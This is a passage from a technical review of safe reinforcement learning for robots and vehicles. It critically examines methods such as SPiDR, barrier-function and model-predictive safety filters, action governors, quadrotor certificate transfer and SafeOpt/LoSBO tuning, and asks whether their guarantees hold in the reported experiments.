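| Domain randomisation's mean real cost | Far above the limit | Far above the limit |

Domain randomisation had met the limit in simulation for both robots. On the car, it also earned less reward than SPiDR, because its faster policies often overshot the goal. SPiDR's mean cost on the car met the limit with λ = 45, the smallest of four non-zero values tested. On the quadruped, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. When As and colleagues repeated the quadruped experiment with a different learning algorithm, PPO, SPiDR again met the limit on the robot, and domain randomisation again met it only in simulation.

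Lowering the cost limit in the simulator did not achieve the same effect. As and colleagues trained policies for the car with limits of 7.5 and 0, and neither was safe on the real car. With a limit of 0, the optimiser failed to find a policy that met the limit even in training, so that result reflects a weakness of the optimiser as much as of lowering the limit. A lower limit also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty concentrates it where the simulators disagree.

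SPiDR completed every quadruped trial without a fall. RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. The setup gave SPiDR an advantage, since RAMU trained on one standard simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

### Whether the guarantee carried over

In their abstract, As and colleagues say that SPiDR has provable guarantees for safe transfer. They write that the robot results "provide empirical evidence that our theoretical guarantees translate to the real-world".

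The experiments give good evidence that the penalty made the policies safer. Setting λ to zero turns SPiDR into ordinary domain randomisation, and that change alone raised the mean cost from within the limit to far above it. This happened on two very different robots and with two learning algorithms.

The evidence for the guarantee is much weaker. The theorem's penalty depends on L_C and the distance between the simulator and the real robot, and As and colleagues measured neither. The robot trials therefore cannot show whether a policy met the limit because λv exceeded that penalty or because the policy drove slowly and the mismatch happened to matter little.

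Lowering λ in response to real trials also weakens the claim that SPiDR is "zero-shot", meaning safe without any data from the real system, because those trials provide such data. As and colleagues reply that the first policy on the robot is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But choosing a large enough λ requires knowing how wrong the simulators are. Stopping when the measured cost is just below the limit also favours settings that had lucky trials.

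Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, write that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual trained policy in its actual environment.

The number of trials limits what can be concluded from the measured costs. The zero-failure bound cannot be applied to the constraint because As and colleagues report means and standard errors over training runs, not how many trials exceeded the limit. For the car, a rare collision at high speed could account for most of the expected cost. If one run in 20 ended in such a collision, there would be a 77% chance of seeing none in five trials of a policy, and a 28% chance of seeing none in all 25 trials of a setting.

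The bound applies to the quadruped's falls, although a fall is a different event from exceeding a joint limit. A policy that did not fall in ten trials could still fall in up to 25.9% of runs. Pooling 50 trials of five policies lowers the bound to 5.8% if the trials are independent. They may not be, because the experimenters used the same robot and repeated the same command sequences. If the trained policy alone determined whether the robot fell, the effective sample size would be five, and the bound would be 45%.

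### Adapting the risk level during deployment

SPiDR's policy stays equally cautious however long the robot runs. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) instead proposes a policy that starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it learns which system it is controlling.

A neural network called an encoder summarises recent transitions in a short list of numbers, the latent context. The policy takes this context as an extra input, so it can act differently on a heavy robot and a light one. The networks are trained in many randomised simulators. They stay fixed during deployment, but the context estimate improves as data arrive.

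The method also predicts the whole distribution of future cost for each action, not just the mean. It then averages the worst 1 − η of that distribution, where η is a risk level between 0 and 1. At η = 0 this is the overall mean, and at η = 0.9 it is the mean of the worst tenth. If the policy's proposed action has too high a cost by this measure, a short optimisation adjusts it to make it safer. The final action lies between the proposed and adjusted actions, closer to the adjusted one when η is high.

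Han and Feng show that without this extra caution, the cost is at most d + L_c · e(N), where d is the cost limit, e(N) is the average error in the context after N real transitions, and L_c is how strongly the cost depends on that error. If L_c is 20 and the error is 0.1, the policy may exceed the limit by up to 2. The deployment is safe if the chosen η lowers the cost by at least that much. As N grows, the error shrinks, so a lower η is enough.

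They prove that a suitable η exists once N exceeds some minimum. The theorem does not cover the first transitions, when the context is least accurate and caution matters most. The proof also requires the cautious policy to strictly reduce cost, but the preceding argument shows only that the policy does not increase it.

Like SPiDR, the method replaces unknown real quantities with simulated ones. Han and Feng estimate L_c, the context error and the benefit of each η in simulation. In theory they use cautious estimates that hold in most simulated environments, but in practice they use medians, which underestimate the context error in half of those environments. They also assume that the real system belongs to the training distribution, so a brake delay that every simulator omits would invalidate this guarantee too.

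Han and Feng compared the methods on Safety Gym's point robot and on a car that smooths out speed changes in a line of traffic. The car's cost rises as the time to a collision with the vehicle ahead or behind shrinks. Their "deployment" tests used 64 new simulated environments, not physical machines. The table gives the costs with their reported spread.

| Method | Point robot: cost (limit 10) | Point robot: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
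|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.86 ± 0.85 | 49.6 | 16.80 ± 3.33 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 ± 1.65 | 43.4 | 18.53 ± 4.15 | 280 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.92 ± 5.45 | 83.2 | 21.58 ± 4.47 | 405 |
| One standard simulator | 29.62 ± 3.73 | 91.4 | 30.98 ± 3.99 | 284 |

Han and Feng's method had a lower cost and a higher reward than SPiDR on both tasks. On the point robot, most of its advantage over standard training came from the context. The cost fell to 10.12 even without the adjustable risk level. Adjusting the risk level brought the cost below the limit but lowered the reward from 54.2 to 49.6. The adjustment mattered most at the start of deployment, when the version without it exceeded the limit.

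SPiDR's violation on the point robot is less conclusive. Earlier work by As and colleagues found SPiDR safe on the same task, but Han and Feng trained every randomised method on a much wider range of parameters. They note that a wide range can make SPiDR's penalty large enough to interfere with learning, and they saw its robot sometimes stop completely to avoid cost. A different λ or a narrower range might have changed the ranking.

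## Safety filters and transferred certificates on quadrotors and vehicles

SPiDR makes the policy cautious during training, whereas a safety filter checks each action just before the machine carries it out. Unlike the glucose shield, which only made dangerous actions less likely, the filters in this section rule them out. A designer can therefore prove that a hard constraint holds at every step, as long as the filter's model covers everything the real system does.

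### How a filter earns a hard guarantee

A safety filter must keep the system out of states that break the constraint and also out of states where it may be too late to avoid breaking it. The braking car from the first section may need 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the obstacle it has not hit anything yet but may no longer be able to avoid a crash. The filter therefore uses a control invariant set, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance the model allows.

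At each step, the filter computes all the states the proposed action could lead to. If they all lie in the invariant set, the filter allows the action. If not, the filter replaces it with an action that passes this check, and the definition of the set guarantees that there is one. A system that starts inside the set therefore never leaves it.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of intervening. Action replacement substitutes a different action, such as a random safe action or the output of a simple fail-safe controller. Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

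### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how much room a state has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the car, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, h is 60 − 40 = 20 metres. The filter accepts an action only if

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) · h(s_t),

where the designer chooses η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, the next value must be at least 16 metres, the one after that at least 12.8, and so on. The car can approach the boundary but never cross it. A smaller η makes the filter intervene earlier.

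Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combine such a filter with a model that improves during training. They start from a rough model and estimate its error with a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The filter then finds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for every error within k standard deviations of the prediction. They restrict h to linear functions of the state, which makes the problem easy enough to solve at every step.

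If such a correction exists in every safe state, their theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set with probability at least 1−δ. When the motors are too weak for a full correction, the filter allows a shortfall ε in the barrier condition but penalizes it very heavily. The guarantee then covers only the larger set h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.2, a shortfall of 0.1 metres per step could put the system up to half a metre past the limit.

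The theorem's probability is hard to interpret. With k = 2, the interval contains the model error at any one state with 95% confidence, but safety requires it to contain the error at every state the system visits. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the interval would contain all of them with probability 0.6%. The true probability is higher because neighbouring states have similar errors, but the proof does not give its value.

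In simulation, the filter kept a pendulum within 1 radian of upright throughout training, although the rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The same learning algorithms without a filter went far outside this range. By the published equations, full motor torque at the edge of the range was about 3.6 times as strong as the pull of gravity, so the filter nearly always had a correction available, which made the task more forgiving. In another task, the controller drove the fourth of five cars and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. No filtered run broke this limit, while almost all unfiltered runs had collisions, even late in training.

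Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer already has a valid safe set. They acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

### Robust model predictive control

Instead of relying on a barrier function, a filter based on model predictive control accepts an action if it can find further actions that keep the system within its limits and bring it to a terminal set, where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. For a quadrotor, the terminal set might consist of hovering states at a safe distance from all obstacles.

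In the robust version, the plan must work for every disturbance in a bounded set. One way to ensure this is to tighten the limits, as in tube-based control. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the last valid plan, which still leads to the terminal set. Moving obstacles make the terminal set change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee in that case.

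In 2020, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad used robust model predictive control to project each action onto the safe set. They tested the method on a linear system with two state variables. They also found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, needs no change to work with the projection, but methods that improve the policy by following a gradient have to include the projection in that gradient. Otherwise, these methods optimise actions that the machine never carries out.

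The hard guarantee requires a bounded set that contains the system's errors. Krasowski and colleagues classify a later method by Zanon and Gros as probabilistic, a category that suits systems whose errors cannot be bounded in this way.

### The robust action governor on adaptive cruise control

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, compute the invariant set by working backwards. They start with a list of the states that break the constraint, then repeatedly add every state from which, whatever the controller does, some allowed disturbance leads to a state already on the list. The states that stay off the list however many times this step is repeated form the largest possible safe set. During operation, the governor makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the next state in this set for every allowed disturbance.

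The governor was tested on a simulated car following another. The time gap, distance divided by speed (with speeds below 5 m/s counted as 5 m/s), had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds. The following car could accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the governor treated the lead car's acceleration as a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

Across 20 training runs, the car with the governor never violated the constraint. Without the governor, the car violated it often at first, because the initial controller aimed for a gap of 2.5 seconds, and still violated it sometimes after training. The governor took about 30 milliseconds to compute each correction, well within the half second between decisions.

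Li and colleagues took the speed of the car ahead from a standard city driving cycle and derived the disturbance bound from the same cycle, so the test could not include a car that brakes harder than the bound allows. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 25 metres, which leaves the following car 55 metres to stop. Braking at 3 m/s², the following car needs 67 metres, so it would hit the car ahead at about 8 m/s.

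The program also stopped the backward calculation after ten rounds, but the proof applies to the limit of that calculation. Ten rounds of half a second each show only that the car can stay safe for the next 5 seconds. The guarantee still holds if the list of unsafe states had stopped growing by the tenth round, but the paper does not report whether it had.

### What the proofs require

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a safety condition that includes several of the necessary assumptions. A vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle at speed v and considers an acceleration a. Let D be the measured distance, ε the largest error in that distance, B the braking the vehicle can rely on and T the longest time until the next decision. The acceleration is safe if

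2B(D − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

With B = 5 m/s², v = 20 m/s, a = 0, T = 0.1 seconds and ε = 1 metre, the vehicle must be more than 43 metres away. It needs 40 metres for braking, 2 for the delay and 1 for the measurement error.

The proof assumes the braking bound B, just as the governor's proof assumes the limit of 1.5 m/s² on the car ahead.

The delay T matters most for barrier filters designed in continuous time. Such a filter might limit a drone's speed towards a wall in proportion to its distance, allowing 4 m/s at 1 metre and 2 m/s at half a metre. This is safe if the speed adjusts continuously. If the computer updates the command only every half second, a drone moving at 4 m/s from 1 metre away hits the wall before the next correction, because it would cover 2 metres in that time. With an update every 0.05 seconds, it travels only 0.2 metres between corrections and the filter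 works.

The filters of Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoid this error by predicting the state at the next sample, but they do not check the constraint between samples. This hardly matters in the cruise control example, because with the permitted accelerations the gap can fall at most 14 centimetres below its limit between two safe samples.

Hunt and colleagues locate obstacles with an image-based object detector and assume that every detected position is correct to within ε. Their method never reached an unsafe state in four simulated environments. They call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy", which seems optimistic for a camera on a road, since ε does not cover a pedestrian the detector misses altogether. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system needs verification too.

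The filter must find a feasible correction at every step. Hunt and colleagues assume that each state reached by safe actions offers another safe action. Even when a safe action exists, the filter may not find it. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that small numerical errors could leave the projection problem without a solution, so they recommend a fail-safe controller as a backup.

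### Filters with known and learned models

Krasowski and colleagues used a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane to compare the three ways of intervening. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No filtered run violated the constraint, but the unfiltered algorithms still violated it after training had converged.

The quadrotor's disturbances came from the same bounded set that the researchers used to compute the invariant set. The result is good evidence that the programs implement the proof correctly, but no evidence that the disturbance set would be large enough for a real quadrotor in wind.

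Action replacement had the highest average reward, although it is the simplest method. Projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. Subtracting a penalty from the reward at every intervention improved performance and made interventions less frequent. The penalty reduces conservatism without affecting the guarantee, because the filter still checks every action.

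*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known model with a learned one. Several neural networks learn the dynamics from recorded data before the policy starts training. A barrier filter then uses their average prediction and a margin for uncertainty. The paper describes this as a way to satisfy hard constraints, but for its Safety-Gymnasium experiments it claims significantly fewer violations than existing methods rather than none.

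The published formulas suggest two possible reasons. First, the margin is proportional to the average noise level that the networks estimate and omits the disagreement between them, which is often the best sign that the data do not cover a state. Second, the filter subtracts the margin from every coordinate of the predicted state, which is cautious only if the danger lies at lower values. Suppose a wall is at x = 10, the predicted position is 9.5 and the margin is 0.3. In the worst case the robot is at 9.8, 0.2 metres from the wall, but the formula evaluates the barrier at 9.2 and gives a distance of 0.8 metres. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the uncertainty from the barrier value h instead.

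The filter also allows a shortfall when it finds no safe action, so Narava and colleagues cannot rely on a proof to rule out violations in that case, even with a perfect margin.

### Transferring a certificate to the full quadrotor

Computing a safe set becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows, so designers often work with a simplified model. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) study how much of a safety guarantee for a simplified model still holds for the full system.

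In a cascade system, an inner part influences an outer part but not the reverse. For example, a quadrotor's tilt determines how it accelerates sideways, but its position does not affect its tilt. Rabiei and colleagues train the policy on a reduced model in which it sets the tilt directly. On the full quadrotor, a low-level controller takes time to bring the tilt to the commanded value.

If the policy keeps the reduced model safe for a whole flight with probability at least 1−δ, the full system stays safe with probability at least

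1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start, and D bounds the expected total change in the commanded tilt over the flight. α is the share of the tracking error that can remain after one step, and β is how much a change in the command adds to the error. L is how strongly a tilt error changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity.

For example, if δ = 0.05, L = 0.5, α = 0.9 and e₀ + βD = 0.03, the last term is 0.5 × 0.03/0.1 = 0.15, so the guaranteed probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80. A faster low-level controller with α = 0.5 would raise it to 0.92.

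The proof adds up the effects of the tracking error over the flight. An error e at one step changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most L·e. The initial error shrinks by the factor α at each step, so it contributes at most L·e₀(1 + α + α² + …) = L·e₀/(1−α) in total. Each change of command adds a new error that shrinks in the same way. The probability of staying safe for the whole flight therefore differs between the two systems by at most the sum of these contributions.

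The bound is useful only if the commands change very little. If the controller removes a tenth of the error at each step, α is 0.9 and β is 1. With tilt in radians as the only inner variable, the 0.03 in the example allows the commanded tilt to change by a total of at most 1.7 degrees over the flight. A quadrotor that tilts forward to start moving and back to stop would soon exceed that.

The theorem also requires a finite constant L, which Rabiei and colleagues justify for systems with Gaussian noise, but the equations of their simulated quadrotor contain no noise. Two slightly different tilts therefore lead with certainty to different next states, and an event can have probability 1 under one tilt and 0 under the other, however small the difference. No finite L exists, so the theorem does not cover the simulation. Adding noise would make L finite, but a small amount of noise gives a large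 L. With their time step and random velocity changes of 0.01 m/s per step, L would be about 20 per radian near hover.

The simulated task was to fly to a goal at a horizontal position of 9 metres without going past it, so any overshoot was a violation. Rabiei and colleagues varied how fast the low-level controller responded (a natural frequency of 2 to 12 rad/s) and how strongly it suppressed oscillation (a damping ratio of 0.2 to 1.0). They ran 100 flights for each setting.

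Failures occurred only at frequencies up to 5 rad/s combined with damping ratios up to 0.6, where the tracking error was also highest. Every other setting had 100 flights without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% per setting.

Rabiei and colleagues write that these results validate the theorem. The results support its practical implication that better tracking makes transfer safer, but the researchers did not estimate L, α, β or D, so there is no numerical bound to compare with the failures.

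The training constraint also differs from the one in the theorem, which requires the expected number of unsafe steps in a flight to be at most δ. The program instead limited the discounted average per step to 0.025. That limit would allow an average of at least five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight.

### From simulated to real flights

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulator that supplies exact gradients. They then ran it unchanged in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with the PX4 flight software. Finally, they ran the same policy on a real quadrotor without a safety filter.

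Their constraint limits a smooth approximation of the highest cost during a flight. The cost rises as the quadrotor approaches an obstacle and is about 0.97 at its surface. For a single flight, the limit of 0.35 corresponds to a closest approach of roughly 11 to 26 centimetres, depending on how long the quadrotor stays near the obstacle.

A theorem shows that endless training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit to within any chosen tolerance, provided the penalty weight changes ever more slowly relative to the policy. The experiments did the opposite, with a learning rate of 0.05 for the penalty weight and 0.0005 for the policy. Tan and colleagues say they chose practical settings for a finite training budget. Even if the condition were met, the theorem would apply only to the training simulator.

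In 10,240 simulated flights with obstacles between start and goal, the average constraint value was 0.57, well above the limit. Even so, only 0.44% of flights ended in a collision when the quadrotor is treated as a point at its centre of mass. In 5% of flights, that point came within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle or entered it, so a frame extending 15 centimetres from the centre would have hit the obstacle. An operator can prevent this by enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input.

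A baseline with a fixed penalty had no collisions and kept the quadrotor's centre at least 66.5 centimetres from obstacles in 95% of flights, but its task cost was 45% higher. With eight obstacles instead of four, this more conservative policy reached the goal in only 58.3% of flights, compared with 99.0% for the constrained policy. Reaching the goal is a poor measure of safety, however, because another baseline, with a weak penalty, reached it in every flight of the main test but collided in 99% of them.

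The next table shows how the policy performed when Tan and colleagues moved it to other systems. An incursion is how far the centre of mass enters an obstacle.

| | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Velocity-tracking cost | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Constraint value (limit 0.35) | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Mean deepest incursion | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | 0 |

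The worst incursion in Gazebo was 97.1 millimetres. Tan and colleagues suggest that unmodelled noise and a different low-level controller caused the increase. They propose enlarging the obstacles during training to compensate. A margin of 10 centimetres would have covered all 100 flights, but a later flight could still exceed it.

None of the ten real flights had an incursion, but this does not rule out a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Ten flights are also not enough to conclude that the real quadrotor was safer than the one in Gazebo. The mean and the worst case imply that at least 20 of the 100 Gazebo flights had an incursion. If the real rate were also 20%, the probability of ten flights without an incursion would be 11%. The constraint value, which uses information from every flight, was nearly as high on the real quadrotor as in Gazebo.

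In a separate real test, the quadrotor flew a circuit of 12 legs among four obstacles and entered one of them by up to 8 centimetres on one leg. If the legs were independent, one failure in 12 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 33.9%. In both real tests, a motion-capture system helped to estimate the quadrotor's position, and the policy received the position and size of every obstacle. The obstacles were virtual cylinders, with physical objects as approximate stand-ins, so entering one did not necessarily mean physical contact.

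### Runtime model monitors

A controller can also test during operation whether the system still behaves like its model. Krasowski and colleagues describe two papers by Fulton and Platzer that combine a safety filter with a monitor that compares each observed transition with the model's predictions. The filter permits only actions covered by a computer-checked proof. The 2018 version is safe if its model is correct, while the 2019 version starts from several models and needs at least one to be correct at all times.

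In the cruise control example, a monitor could calculate the acceleration of the car ahead from two successive measurements of relative speed and the following car's own acceleration. A result outside ±1.5 m/s² would show that the governor's assumption no longer holds. However, if measurement noise can make each speed reading wrong by 0.2 m/s, the calculated acceleration over half a second can be wrong by 0.8 m/s². The monitor must either accept values up to 2.3 m/s² or raise false alarms.

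A monitor detects a wrong assumption only after the system has violated it. In the earlier example, where the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the alarm comes half a second later, after the following car has travelled 10 metres. If the alarm triggers emergency braking at 8 m/s², the following car needs another 25 metres and stops with 20 metres to spare. If it is still limited to the governor's 3 m/s², it crashes despite the alarm.

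## Safe tuning of controller parameters with Gaussian processes

A safety filter needs a model of how the machine moves. An engineer tuning an existing controller may have no such model, but can run the machine with different settings and measure the results. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, automates this tuning and aims to avoid unsafe settings from the first trial. Its guarantee is a chance constraint on the whole tuning run, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ, no trial uses an unsafe setting.

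### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints that are separate from performance. Let a be the settings, for example two controller gains. The performance f(a) and the safety margins g(a) are unknown functions, and a setting is safe if every margin is at least zero. A margin could be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. The algorithm works as follows:

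1. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe, perhaps with poor performance.
2. The algorithm runs the machine with that setting and takes noisy measurements of performance and margins.
3. It fits a Gaussian process, as Cheng and colleagues did for their filter, to the measurements of each function. The prediction for a setting has a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) that grows with the distance from tested settings. A formula called the kernel specifies how similar the values at two settings should be.
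4. It draws a confidence band from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets the width.
5. It treats a setting as safe only if the lower edge of the band is at least zero for every margin. (The original version also uses a limit on how steeply the functions can change.)
6. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might perform best and those that might reveal further safe settings. It tries the one with the widest band, then returns to step 3.

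SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach through safe ones. If an unsafe region separates the starting point from a better setting, SafeOpt may never try that setting.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. They first tuned two gains for a sideways step of 1 metre, over a range that included values certain to cause a crash. The only constraint was that no setting should perform much worse than the initial one. After 30 flights, the algorithm had found a fast, smooth response without trying any setting that violated this constraint.

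The same kind of constraint failed with a second controller because a low tracking error did not ensure a safe flight. The search moved towards aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, and the quadrotor crashed. Berkenkamp and colleagues then limited how fast the quadrotor could rotate to 0.5 rad/s, and the search stopped before exceeding this limit. With the same limit and a maximum average tracking error of 0.2 metres, they also tuned the controller for flights around a circle at 1 m/s. The algorithm used the results to predict safe settings for higher speeds, up to 1.8 m/s.

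These flights show that SafeOpt can work on hardware, but they provide little evidence about δ. The guarantee applies to complete tuning runs, and there were only a few. The 30 flights of the first run were not independent, because the algorithm used earlier results to choose each setting. Even if they had been independent, the zero-failure bound would be 9.5% per flight.

The theorem also applies to the underlying margin g(a), not to individual flights, which vary around it. For the rotation limit, the typical margin was below 0.1 rad/s, and the researchers set the noise in their model to 0.1 rad/s. If flights varied that much, a setting with a margin of 0.05 rad/s would count as safe but exceed the limit in about 31% of flights.

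### What the theorem assumes

The safety theorem needs a safe starting setting and three further assumptions:

- The unknown functions belong to the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains weighted sums of kernel curves and their limits.
- Their norm in that space is at most a known number B.
- The measurement noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution of known spread, or rarer.

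The band must also have the width

β = B + 4R · √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where R is the noise level and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could contain about the functions. (Berkenkamp and colleagues write β^(1/2) for this width.) The true functions then lie inside their bands at every setting and in every trial with probability at least 1−δ, so a setting with a non-negative lower edge is safe.

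The norm measures how large a function is and how sharply it can vary. Suppose the kernel is exp(−distance²/2), the current gain has a safety margin of 1, and measurements have no noise, so β equals B. Raising the gain by 0.46 gives a kernel value of 0.9, so the model predicts a margin of 0.9 with σ = √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. If the true margin there is −0.2, the function's norm must be at least 2.7, whereas a function that falls only to 0.9 can have a norm as low as 1.

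The table shows the lower edge of the band for three choices of B, when the true function has a norm of 2.7.

| Assumed B | Gain raised by 0.1 (true margin 0.75) | Gain raised by 0.46 (true margin −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| 20 | −1.00 | −7.8 |

With B = 2, the algorithm classifies the unsafe setting as safe. With B = 3, it correctly rejects that setting and can still take the smaller step. With B = 20, it rejects even the smaller step. If settings are 0.1 apart, it cannot leave its starting point.

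### A fixed width in place of the theoretical one

On the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the width β to 2 instead of using the theorem's value, which they warn may be impractically conservative. Other groups used 3 or 4. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that setting β by hand voids the guarantee, and they know of no earlier implementation that avoided such shortcuts. As with SPiDR's λ, a number chosen by hand replaces an unknown constant. The theoretical width is never less than B, so a width of 2 can agree with the theorem only if B is below 2.

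According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a confidence interval of constant width roughly limits the failure probability per trial, not over the whole run, so the risk accumulates as it does in Cheng and colleagues' filter. With β = 2 and normally distributed prediction errors, thirty independent trials at the edge of the apparent safe set would have a 50% chance of including an unsafe one. The real risk is lower because many trials lie well inside the set.

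To measure how often a width of 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, taken between 0 and 1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band. On average, at least part of the function lay outside the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

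The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum possible for that average, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. A likely reason is the lack of measurements outside the range from 0 to 1. Far from the data, the band extends only from about −2 to 2, whereas a function with a norm of 10 can reach values up to 10. The lower edge there is so low that SafeOpt would usually not try those settings, so these failures do not directly measure the risk of an unsafe trial.

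Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting with β = 2. When they used a valid formula for the width with δ = 0.01 but set B to 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 of 10,000 runs did so. The next table shows the results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function. Final performance is scaled so that 100% is the function's true maximum and 0% is the safety limit.

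| Width of the band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula with B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The often-cited danger of a fixed width therefore depends heavily on the function. The rate of 28.62% is the worst among 100 functions and about seven times the average. With B = 2.5, the average is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem guarantees at most 1% for every function that meets its assumptions, and an engineer has only one machine, which may be the worst case. The correct B provided safety, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring.

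We don't know how dangerous a width of 2 is on a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues chose a norm of 10, but the norm of the quadrotor's safety margins is unknown. They acknowledge that fixed widths have worked in practice, but object that SafeOpt is meant for problems where no failure is acceptable, so an engineer cannot first try several widths to see which one is safe.

The kernel can also be wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed its length scale, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, before the flights. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, they found violations in 12.57% of all runs. They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average.

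### Why engineers cannot supply B

Fiedler and colleagues examined the known expressions for the norm and found none that lets an engineer derive an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Some expressions require the function's exact values at more and more points, but an engineer has only noisy values, and a finite number of points generally gives only a lower bound. For many common kernels, the norm is also a weighted sum over frequencies, with more weight on rapid variations. This expression explains what the norm means, but an engineer who knows a quadrotor's mass and motor power still can't use them to work out how much rapid variation its safety margin contains.

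A very large B does not solve the problem either. It can stop exploration, as in the table, and without typical values for comparison nobody can say which B is large enough. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that deriving a reliable bound from established engineering knowledge is "at present" impossible. They consider it harmless in most cases to assume that the function belongs to the RKHS.

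### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), in which the confidence band no longer decides what is safe. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the margin can change with the setting, and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a margin y at setting a, LoSBO adds every setting a′ to the safe set for which

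y − E − L · |a′ − a| ≥ 0.

The proof takes one step. The true margin at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L · |a′ − a| between a and a′. If E and L are correct bounds, every trial uses a safe setting, and the guarantee has no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process still guides the search, but a poor choice of β can only slow it down.

In the earlier example, the margin never changes by more than 2.7 per unit of gain. With L = 3 and E = 0, LoSBO permits the gain to increase by up to 0.33, where the margin is still positive. With L = 2, it permits increases of up to 0.5, which includes the unsafe setting at 0.46. LoSBO therefore fails in the same way as SafeOpt if its constant is too low, but engineers can at least interpret L, because it bounds a rate of change.

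On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. Fiedler and colleagues set its slope limit, L, 10% above the steepest slope they found on the true function. The lack of unsafe runs therefore supports the safety proof and the program, but doesn't show that an engineer could choose a safe L without knowing the true function. They have no proof that LoSBO explores enough to find the best reachable setting, although it didn't get stuck short of that setting in their tests.

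In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) raise the main objection to LoSBO, which is that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too. Fiedler and colleagues accept that users must judge these limits case by case, using physical knowledge or a detailed simulator. Estimating the slope limit L from trials on the machine would not help, because those trials would already have to be safe.

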